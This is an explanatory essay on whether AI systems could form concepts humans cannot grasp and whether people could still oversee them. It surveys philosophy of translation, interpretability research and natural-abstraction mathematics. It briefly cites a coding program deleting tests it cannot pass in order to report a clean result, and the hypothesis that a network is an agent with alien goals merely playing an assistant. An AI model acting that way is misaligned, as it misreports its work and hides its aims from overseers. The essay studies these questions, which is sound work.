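# Could AI develop intelligence that does not depend on human concepts, and could we still control it?

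## What would it mean for an AI's intelligence not to depend on human concepts?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that learn their behaviour from data. During training, a network forms its own internal categories for sorting its inputs, and nothing in the procedure requires these to match the categories that people use. Researchers and philosophers have begun to ask how much the two could differ, and whether people could still oversee a system whose categories they did not share.

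In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system that works through abstract concepts and whose overall behaviour cannot be described in a way people can fully understand. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Because this intelligence comes from a process so unlike the one that produced ours, Pachocki thinks we cannot assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new cases as a person would. He also does not think it is directly comparable to human intelligence. A system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough respects, even if it does not match them in all.

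His conclusions are mostly practical. He expects AI systems to do increasingly more of the work of developing their successors, and he believes that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns and wants governments to coordinate. He claims less about minds than the title suggests. The word "alien" appears only in the title and in a late phrase, "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He never says that these systems think in concepts people could not learn. The safety method on which OpenAI has bet most heavily is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which assumes that at least that part of the model's thinking uses concepts people can learn.

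### How a network comes to have representations

For decades many researchers expected AI to consist of explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Wright, who writes on science and religion, recalls this approach, in which a person can understand a program completely by reading its rules. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on explicit rules. A sentence or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces the network's output, such as a probability for every possible next word. The numbers the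 network computes along the way for a particular input are called activations.

A network's weights start out random, so its output is useless. A training program compares the output with the right answer, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this with many examples. Nobody specifies which aspects of the input the network should keep track of. To give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the network has to keep track of the fact that "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes in between. If doing so lowers the error over many sentences, the weights change until some pattern in the activations occurs with plural subjects and later layers use it. That pattern is a representation, an internal state that reliably tracks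 something and affects what the system does next.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from a group at the Icaro Foundation, treats both halves of this definition as important. It writes a network's internal state at some point as a list of activations, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ), and the space of all possible states as *Z*. Any subset of *Z* defines a property in the minimal sense that some states have it and others don't, but almost all of these subsets are arbitrary divisions that the network never uses. The paper counts an internal structure as a representation only if it varies systematically with a regularity across contexts and plays a reproducible part in the computation. The best evidence comes from altering the pattern and seeing whether the output changes in a specific and repeatable way. A correlation between the pattern and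 a human category is weaker evidence.

A representation can be spread across several units. In Word2Vec, an early system that assigned each word a list of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". A relation between words therefore corresponded to a direction in the space defined by those numbers. Researchers call such a pattern a feature when they treat it as a single thing.

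How much of this comes from people depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict mostly human-written text. Human categories are among the most prominent regularities in that text, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a model's representations and human concepts. They add that prediction may also favour intermediate distinctions that no writer had in mind.

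In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers reward outcomes without showing the model how to reach them. The reward may come from people who rate the model's answers, a method that Pachocki calls key to the early AI assistants. People then contribute judgments instead of whole texts. He writes that another AI now usually does the evaluating, against a written "spec" or "constitution" that people supply. For a mathematical problem or a piece of software, the reward can be just a score that records whether the answer was right or the program ran. Such a score marks a line of reasoning as successful but carries no information about how a person would have described it. It does not erase the concepts the model learned in pretraining, but it puts no pressure on any new ones to resemble ours.

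### Independence of origin and independence of content

A concept may be independent of people because the system did not learn it from them, or because people cannot translate it. A translation here is a mapping from the system's representations to human concepts that stays correct in new situations. Neither kind of independence implies the other. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to human groups on different continents that formed concepts for the same stable regularities in the world without sharing a language or schooling. A network trained without any human language might form the concept of an edge or a river in the same way, and people would recognise it at once.

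Conversely, a model trained only on human writing could in principle form an internal distinction that none of the writers had. The two kinds of independence may also occur together. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time to a chemical. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a network trained on these readings could distinguish smells in ways that people have no natural perceptual category or compact description for.

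Pachocki's "fundamentally different process" is a separate point, about how the learning happens. Today's language models learn from human material, but through a process unlike any human upbringing. People disagree about whether learning differently produces a different kind of mind. Wright tells Mounk that these machines are a lot like the human mind because they perform its core cognitive functions, though he grants that not everyone in the field would agree.

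### What people mean by "alien"

The word covers at least four properties, and Pierucci and colleagues do the debate a service by pulling them apart.

One meaning is that the AI has an unfamiliar profile of abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the fullest account of this idea. It treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so any single score depends on a choice of weights, and an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman performance with errors that few people would make. The weaknesses they cite, such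 as trouble with everyday visual scenes, may disappear within the next few generations of models, but their argument requires only that AI's abilities remain uneven.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish outward familiarity, which a system has if it acts like us on tasks that call for intelligence, from inward familiarity, which requires the same underlying mechanisms as ours. This distinction helps explain the disagreement with Wright, since two systems can perform the same function by quite different means. Their main evidence of an inward difference is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people see no change, but which an image-recognition network now mislabels. Critics took such failures to show that the networks had understood nothing. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to features of the image that the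 human eye cannot pick up, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree. The network therefore uses a distinction that people don't perceive, but people may still be able to understand it, just as physicists can reason about ultraviolet light without seeing it.

Goals are a separate matter, and a goal can be foreign to a system's makers while remaining easy to describe. For example, a coding program might delete the tests it cannot pass so that it can report a clean result. Nobody wanted it to pursue that goal, but the goal can be described in one sentence. Pierucci and colleagues take a more radical hypothesis from work by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the assistant, and its goals could be "alien or inscrutable". Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a different view, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training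 selects and refines one of them, the assistant, whose aims an observer can analyse in roughly human terms. They present the more radical hypothesis as a possibility to test against.

Other ideas are ones that people had not had but can follow. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for research directions that are coherent but that no existing community is likely to propose. The team broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", each a short statement of a method or mechanism. One model learned which atoms plausibly occur together in a paper. A second learned, from the past work of 39,791 authors, which combinations some group of researchers is well placed to propose. The team then scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms, favouring those that were plausible but unlikely to be proposed, and had a language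 model write up the best 300. Human experts rated the results, on average, as highly as those of the strongest competing method.

In a further test, the team built everything from pre-2025 data and checked the selections against papers from 2025. Selecting under one per cent of the candidates recovered the combinations in those papers at 35.9 times the rate of chance, but at only 3.24 times for strictly novel combinations, even with extra weight on unavailability. The proposals are alien in how they were assembled, but every atom came from a human paper, human judges could assess the proposals, and human authors later published some of the combinations themselves.

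The fourth property is the strong one. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. Let *M* be the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Let *H* be the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them; refusal, sentiment and geographical location are familiar members. The remainder is

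*X* = *M* \ *H*,

that is, everything in *M* that is not in *H*. They call the members of *X* xeno-representations; "alien concepts" is a plainer name. Human concepts that the model lacks fall outside the scheme, so it takes no view on whose stock of concepts is the larger. The definition also leaves open whether *X* has any members in a real system. The group argues that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions, but treats their presence in trained models as an empirical question, and the specimens in the paper are hypothetical.

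An alien concept is also different from a hidden one. Activations that nobody has decoded may carry familiar concepts, just as a diary in private shorthand may describe ordinary events. Conversely, researchers might locate an alien concept, measure when it is active and change a model's behaviour by altering it, yet still be unable to say what it distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues call locating and manipulating a concept in this way "designation", and saying what it distinguishes "interpretation".

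### Four grades of distance

The definition depends heavily on the word "adequate". What belongs to *H* depends on the concepts that human interpreters have, and people keep acquiring new ones. The paper also applies the definition inconsistently. Its first hypothetical example of a xeno-representation is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. As the paper notes, this pattern can be described completely in human terms, so it should belong to *H*. A scale with four grades handles such examples better than a single boundary does.

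Some distinctions are unnamed but easy to explain. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, while English speakers can call both "blue". One sentence is enough to explain the difference to an English speaker. The spelling pattern is also unnamed but easy to explain.

Other concepts can be learned with study. A beginner cannot tell two similar warblers apart by their song, and written descriptions help only a little, but a season outdoors with an experienced birdwatcher is usually enough. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a person has learned a "machine concept", meaning any property whose value for a given input is determined by some function of the machine. Its examples range from "the machine refuses to answer" to an imaginary "superhuman chess strategy concept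 37". The model teaches the concept through examples and quizzes. The learner then predicts whether the concept applies to a new chess position, and the examiner compares that prediction with the machine's own value. A person can pass such a test without being able to put the concept into words. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* suggests why the lessons might be short. In its account, a teacher shares a concept by passing on a few examples, and the learner can develop the intended concept from them because both face the same world.

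When a distinction can't be derived from a short starting point, a full statement of it may be too long to be practical. For example, a lender's formula might sort loan applicants by several thousand weighted combinations of income, address and payment history. A clerk could print it out and work through any single applicant by hand, but nobody could hold the whole formula in mind, and any summary short enough to remember would misclassify some applicants.

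The last grade consists of concepts that no amount of explanation or training could teach a person. People cannot give an example of one, so the comparison has to come from another species. A dog can learn the rhythm of its household's week but not the idea of a leap year. Whether any concept is similarly out of reach for people is an open question. Only these last two grades belong firmly in *X*. A learnable distinction leaves *X* once somebody learns it, and a distinction that merely lacks a name was never in *X*.

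The grade matters for control because it determines what overseers would need. Safety tests look for things that people can specify in advance, such as deception or power seeking. If a dangerous distinction only lacks a name, people can add it to the tests as soon as someone notices it. A distinction that takes study requires specialists and time, and time may be scarce if new models arrive faster than people can learn the old ones. If a full statement of the distinction would be impractically long, people could still check individual cases, or have software check them. If the distinction is beyond human grasp, they would have to rely on measures that require no interpretation, such as blocking an action or suppressing an internal pattern whose effects they have measured. The grade doesn't determine how capable a system is, whether anyone can read its reasoning, or whether it shares our goals.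 For example, a weak system could use an untranslatable concept harmlessly, and a very capable one could pursue a disastrous goal using ordinary human concepts.

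## Could there be concepts that no human can grasp?

If no human could grasp a concept, it is hard to see how people could find out that anyone or anything was using it. Donald Davidson argued from this difficulty in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), concluding that nobody can make good sense of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking. Other philosophers replied that we can infer nothing about what exists from the limits of our understanding, and more recent work has extended the dispute to AI.

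### Davidson's argument

Davidson argued against the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories that organises experience. Relativists held that two peoples might have schemes so different that neither could express what the other believed. For Davidson, two speakers share a scheme if one's language can be translated into the other's, so an alien scheme would come with a language that we could not translate. Translation might fail completely, with no significant range of sentences being translatable, or only in part.

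One quick argument against a complete failure of translation is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't language. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought that this argument did little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. He also considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. We would have only our interpretation of what they told us, and we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood them.

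The relativist therefore needs a way to identify something as a language without relying on translation. Davidson found two candidates in the literature: a language organises the world (or our experience of it), or it fits the world. Organising requires separate things to organise. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise only the closet itself. A language that organises familiar things must already pick them out much as ours does. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable".

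The last step is to ask whether we understand truth apart from translation. Davidson relied on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski had proposed, Convention T. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If this is our best account of truth in another language, Davidson argued, we have no independent idea of truth with which to describe a language as true but untranslatable.

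This is the most doubtful step in the argument. Convention T tests theories that we write in our own language, so such a theory can cover only sentences that we can translate. But the sentences it leaves out may still be true or false.

Davidson accepted that translation between languages can partly fail. One language may contain simple predicates that no predicate of another language matches, and we can make sense of such a gap because the translation around it succeeds and both languages pick out the same objects. But he denied that partial failure gives the relativist a clear notion of a different conceptual scheme. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently, and we can choose between these explanations only by assuming that he is right about most other things. When people diverge from us, nothing forces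 us to say that their concepts differ rather than their opinions. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

The alien concepts that interest AI researchers are mostly of the local kind. A language model deals with words, programs and molecules that people can also identify, and many of its representations match human concepts. A distinction with no human match would be a gap in an otherwise successful translation, and Davidson's argument allows such gaps. The argument applies to a system that shares nothing with us, and even then it limits only what we could justifiably claim about the system. To conclude that no such system could exist, we would also have to assume that a difference nobody could recognise is not a real difference.

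### Truths beyond a mind's reach

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel attacked the idea that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, a kind of idealism he attributed to Davidson. Terence Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) sets out Nagel's reasoning. Nagel found the idea "crazily self-important" at first sight, since we are a small and accidental part of the universe. He noted that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old cannot grasp some truths that other adults can, and he imagined beings as far above us as we are above them, who might conceive of things that we never could.

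The analogy is persuasive, but Edward points out that it only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski, which was Davidson's reason for departing from intuition. Edward offers a different case, in which a chess player resigns and a child who knows the rules asks why. The players explain, and show on the board, that one side could force checkmate in four moves, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child can understand simple checkmates but will never understand this one. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move".

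Davidson could therefore accept that some truths are beyond us while maintaining that our language can express them. This means a correct translation of an AI's reasoning might not be enough for us to oversee it. An AI could reason entirely in familiar concepts and still produce an argument that no person could follow, because of its capability rather than its concepts.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Another type of mind may be able to grasp the same property, and the property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist. McGinn also describes an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the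 concept of an atom, so it could not explain phenomena that depend on atoms. It might still notice that they needed explaining, and would then be permanently puzzled. People might be in a similar position with an AI system if they could see that it succeeded but never work out what it was responding to.

McGinn's own candidate for something the human mind cannot reach is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He argues, for instance, that introspection could never reveal it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that his arguments show only that we cannot grasp the answer intuitively, which is a different and less serious limitation than being unable to state a true theory. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which may never make intuitive sense to anyone, yet physicists can use Schrödinger's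 equation to describe how particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry concede that this does not prove that the human mind can reach everything.

This distinction makes the possibility McGinn raises less threatening in practice. An inspector who could state what a system was tracking, and predict when it would respond, could do much of the inspection without any feeling of insight. Closure in the stronger sense would make that impossible. McGinn gives good reason to think such closure could exist, since we have no guarantee that our minds can form every useful concept, but he has not established an actual case.

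### Alien contents and alien metasemantics

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) distinguishes two ways an AI might differ from us. Its states and outputs might differ in content, which is what they mean, or in metasemantics, which concerns the facts that give them that meaning. On one well-known account, for example, the name "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of uses leads back to him.

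In their example of alien content, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to instances of the factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might be something that fits no human category.

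Their example of alien metasemantics is GPT-3, an early large language model trained on web pages from an archive called Common Crawl. When the model produces "snow is white", the sentence's meaning might depend on how the archive's software extracted and stored the text, rather than on the conventions of English speakers. The sentence could still have the ordinary content that snow is white. Conversely, a system might have alien contents that arise in a familiar way.

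Cappelen and Dever think an account of where meaning comes from needs a defence. If somebody claimed that a pet rock was reporting snow because of the position of its quartz crystals, we would want to know why the crystals should give it a meaning. The Common Crawl proposal needs a similar defence. They suggest asking what contents are for, such as explaining and assessing what a system does, and whether the proposed facts could supply something that serves those purposes.

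They also reply to Davidson directly. First, an interpreter might recognise that a system was intelligently sorting objects into categories and find that no human category sorted them the same way. This conflicts with Davidson less than they suppose, because he had already allowed for unmatched predicates. Their second, more fundamental reply is that Davidson's method of interpretation needs a subject with beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI may have none of these but still have contents. A follower of Davidson could answer that without beliefs, desires or rational action there is nothing to interpret. Their reply was also easier to make about GPT-3, which only continued text, than it is about systems that carry out research and operate computers, because this purposeful behaviour gives an interpreter much more evidence.

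Cappelen and Dever think some communication is possible even where translation fails. One approach, which they call bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. For example, a description in words can convey part of what a painting represents. Similarly, "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. The other approach, integration, is to learn the alien content itself. People could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature an AI picks out when its red light flashes. This is easy but adds little, because people could use the word without knowing what the feature is. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature directly, just as people can use an expert's term with the expert's meaning. They admit that this kind of deference may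 not work with a machine.

Their optimism is reasonable when an AI's concepts apply to things that we can also identify, because we can compare cases. It is less convincing for another of their examples, a mapping system that keeps redesigning its maps until they no longer represent objects and properties in any way we recognise. Bridging is risky even in the easier cases, because a human concept that matches the system's on every example anyone has checked may still differ from it in a new situation.

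### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues rest their claim that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions on a counting argument.

A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from some fixed alphabet. All such strings can be put in a single numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Mathematicians call a collection that can be numbered in this way countable. Some strings describe nothing, and different strings can describe the same property, so there are no more describable properties than strings. The properties that people can describe are therefore countable too.

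Now treat each activation as an exact real number, so that the set *Z* of possible states is infinite. Any subset of *Z* counts as a property. The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor showed why no numbered list can contain all the subsets of an infinite set. Let *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on be the describable properties, and choose an endless series of different states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Define a new property *Q* by this rule:

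*sₙ* has *Q* if and only if *sₙ* does not have *Pₙ*.

*Q* differs from *P*₁ on *s*₁, from *P*₂ on *s*₂, and so on down the list. So *Q* is not on the list, and at least one property has no finite description. Nearly all properties have no finite description, because removing a countable collection from an uncountable one leaves an uncountable remainder.

The proof is sound, but it counts arbitrary divisions of the states as well as any that a network uses, so we cannot infer from it what trained networks represent. Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions. These theorems apply whether or not a function makes sense to people, but they do not establish which functions training will produce.

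The infinite case is also weak evidence about real AI, because no real network could use one of the properties that Cantor's argument shows to be indescribable. A network that uses a property has to compute it, and the network's code and weights are a finite description of that computation, even if they run to billions of numbers.

Physical networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A property either includes or excludes each state, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 strings of up to 1,000 bits (zeros and ones). Even if every string described a different property, these descriptions would cover only about

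2¹⁰⁰¹ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2²³,

or one property in 8.4 million. Yet 1,024 bits are enough to describe any property completely, with a one for each state that has it and a zero for each that does not. The gap between properties and descriptions has become a matter of length.

Some properties can be described much more briefly than by listing the states that have them. "An odd number of units is on" picks out 512 of the toy network's 1,024 states in a few words. Most properties have no pattern that allows a description shorter than the list. The list would fit on a page for the toy network, but a network with 300 on-off units would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write out the list.

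A short description does not guarantee understanding either, as Edward's chess example shows. The important question for AI is whether training produces useful distinctions that people can neither state briefly nor learn another way, and we cannot answer it by counting.

### Can people keep extending their grasp?

People have repeatedly come to understand things that once seemed beyond them. Instruments detect ultrasound, X-rays and gravitational waves, which our unaided senses cannot detect (The Next Web, 2019). Mathematics lets people calculate with infinite quantities that they cannot picture. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that the movement of the Earth, and the idea that invisible organisms can kill people, were once as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics is now. Strong chess players have learned some concepts from a machine.

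*The end of science?* (2020) draws on this record to argue that anyone who claims a mystery is permanent should show that no combination of our tools for extending the mind would bring us closer to solving it. People can combine these tools in an open-ended number of ways. Nobody has shown that every combination would fail, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims that we will never solve a particular problem.

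However, the challenge does not show that humans can grasp every concept. The history of science records only the ideas that people managed to grasp, so it leaves out any they never came near. An open-ended process can also go on forever without reaching everything, just as the sequence of even numbers never includes an odd one. And people may get closer to a solution while still falling well short of understanding it.

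An instrument can turn a signal that people can't detect into a visible trace, but somebody still has to work out what the trace means. Study works well when many cases follow from a compact principle, or when a learner can pick up the pattern from examples. If the shortest description of a distinction is an enormous list, no principle can condense it, and people can only check its use case by case.

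## Is there reason to expect any capable learner to arrive at our concepts?

People have a good chance of learning a distinction if it follows from a compact principle. Whether the distinctions inside AI systems will follow from such principles depends partly on the world these systems learn about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes, in what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world itself leads capable learners of many different designs to a limited set of concepts. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of part of the world that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction.

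### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) combines three claims, one of which is about physics. For most systems, the information that matters far away can be expressed in far fewer numbers than it would take to describe the whole system. A turning gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity. But an engineer predicting how the gear will affect the rest of the machine needs only its speed of rotation and perhaps a few other quantities, because the jitter of any single atom is lost in noise.

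Another claim is that many kinds of learners will come to use roughly the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the reasoning with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse can't predict how the movement of each of the cat's hairs will affect it, but it can predict the effects of the cat's position and direction. An animal with very different goals would still need to keep track of where the cat was going.

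The remaining claim is that most human concepts are among these summaries. It could be false even if the other two were true, because machines might converge on summaries that people do not use.

Chan, Lang and Jenner identify two further claims within the second claim. The first is that learners settle on particular concepts. A learner studying a gear with rotation speed *ω* and temperature *T* could track *aω* + *bT* for any numbers *a* and *b*, which would give an endless range of slightly different concepts, but the hypothesis requires it to settle on something close to *ω* and *T*. The second is that any general-purpose learner can learn all the natural abstractions, just as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept after one winter. Otherwise an AI could think entirely in natural abstractions that people could not understand.

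### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of what would make a concept translatable. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the observations. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*.

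A latent *L* meets the mediation condition if

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *L*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *L*).

Once an agent knows *L*, learning *X*₁ doesn't help it predict *X*₂ any better, because *L* contains all the information the two parts share.

It meets the redundancy condition if either part is enough to determine it, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

*L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

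Real cases rarely satisfy this exactly, so the approximate version requires only that the entropies *H*(*L* | *X*₁) and *H*(*L* | *X*₂) be small. These measure, in bits, how much uncertainty about *L* remains once *X*₁ or *X*₂ is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature reading. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk provide no further information about those in another chunk far enough away.

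The main theorem is that if Alice's latent *A* is natural and Bob's latent *B* mediates between the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, then *A* is a function of *B*. The exact case has a short proof. Fix any value of *B*. Because *B* mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). But both of these quantities equal *A*, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of *B* therefore goes with exactly one value of *A*.

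The converse also holds. Only a natural latent guarantees that Alice's *A* can be recovered from whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, since it gives him no further information about *X*₂ once he knows it, and so it mediates. For *A* to be recoverable from *X*₁, *X*₁ alone must determine it. The same goes for *X*₂, which gives the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the theorem guarantees that her natural concept can be recovered from his latent, but his latent may also contain any amount of detail that she cannot express. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural. The theorem can therefore give us reason to think that an AI will have some of our concepts, but it cannot rule out that the AI will also have alien ones.

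It also depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. They must also agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts, and each one's latent must account for the whole connection between the parts.

### A coin, and two variables that fail

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and Alice and Bob, who do not know this, watch 1,000 flips. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 flips and *X*₂ the last 500. The typical error in estimating the bias from one half is

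√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.02,

so the two halves give nearly the same answer. Given the bias, the halves are independent, because the coin has no memory. The bias therefore mediates exactly and is redundant to a good approximation.

Alice has to round her estimate of the bias, because no finite number of flips can fix it to every decimal place. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, each half will give 0.6 about 98 per cent of the time. But a rounded value of 0.6 covers anything from 0.55 to 0.65, and within that range an unusually high first half still makes a high second half more likely. Finer rounding would improve mediation but weaken redundancy. Even for a coin, the theorem is useful only because it allows small errors in both conditions.

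Now suppose that Bob's latent is the complete record of the first 500 flips. It mediates, as *X*₁ always does, but it fails redundancy badly. Someone who had seen only the second half of the flips would still have about 485 bits of uncertainty about the record, nearly one bit per flip. Alice can estimate the bias by counting the heads in Bob's record, but she can't reconstruct the record from the bias.

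A variable can also fail the other condition, mediation. An example is the latent that records which side came up more often. It is redundant, because with this coin each half will almost certainly give heads. But a person who knew only that heads were in the majority would still learn from a first half with 60 per cent heads that the second half would probably be close to 60 per cent too.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a similar case, with two batches of 1,000 flips and every bias equally likely at the outset. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. Their theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

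The result depends on how the observations are grouped. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails if every flip counts as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls of a die into two sets of 500 for a similar reason. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be determined from either part and the parts are independent given that quantity.

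### Do concepts come from the world or from the observer?

The theorem concerns agents that already have certain latents, so it does not show whether real learners will acquire them. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they will. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can, which should suit a system that can pass only limited information between stages of its processing. It also contains the most information that any redundant variable can, which should help a system that has to cope with losing individual inputs.

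*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike, including in their sensors, computing limits and goals. For example, if one of two otherwise identical learners has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to develop a concept of blue.

A player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white squares and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. At the end, the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could list what to do at each of the 36 squares, but a program that has to be short would do better to sort the squares into top and bottom. If the scoring instead rewards white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle, a short program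 will probably sort them into rim and middle. Two players with the same world, senses and computing limits could therefore form different concepts because they had different goals.

The essay argues that if systems have to match in all these respects before they converge, the hypothesis comes close to claiming only that identical systems have identical concepts. It also challenges readers to name any abstraction, and promises to design a system that lacks it.

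A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that learners must share an environment but don't need similar senses if they are capable enough, as people's use of instruments shows. The defender accepted that a failure to converge across different goals would count against the hypothesis, provided that the systems achieved those goals and the goals rewarded general-purpose abilities. Weaker or narrower systems might use only some of the natural abstractions. Another commenter proposed putting both players on the same board, where each would have to predict the other's moves. This would give the top-and-bottom player a reason to learn about the rim and the middle.

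This answer works for the game, whose world is too small to require much beyond the score. But it could make the hypothesis impossible to test, because if a system lacks a supposedly natural concept, a defender can always say the system was not general enough. Researchers would need a measure of generality that did not refer to the system's concepts, and they would have to choose it before looking inside the system.

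The reply also supports a weaker conclusion than the hypothesis may suggest. Honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. People have learned to read the dance, but according to the essay, this took years of study by those who particularly wanted to understand bees. An AI might likewise be able to learn a human concept whenever it had a reason to, while doing most of its reasoning without that concept. Its ability to learn would then be of little help to an overseer who hoped to read that reasoning.

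### What the mathematics leaves out

Chan, Lang and Jenner examined the theory two years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper, and several of their criticisms still apply. One is that whether a system contains redundant information depends on the variables used to describe it. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If we describe them by their two positions, there is redundant information, because either position reveals which side both are on. A physicist could equally well describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone.

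Wentworth argues that physical influences are local, so the world is already divided into neighbouring regions, and a learner has no reason to combine the states of regions that are far apart. This works well for gears and gases. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not fully persuaded, because physicists routinely describe many scattered particles by their centre of mass. The 2025 theorem does not resolve this difficulty, because it assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide the world. A person and an AI would have to reach that agreement before the theorem could help them.

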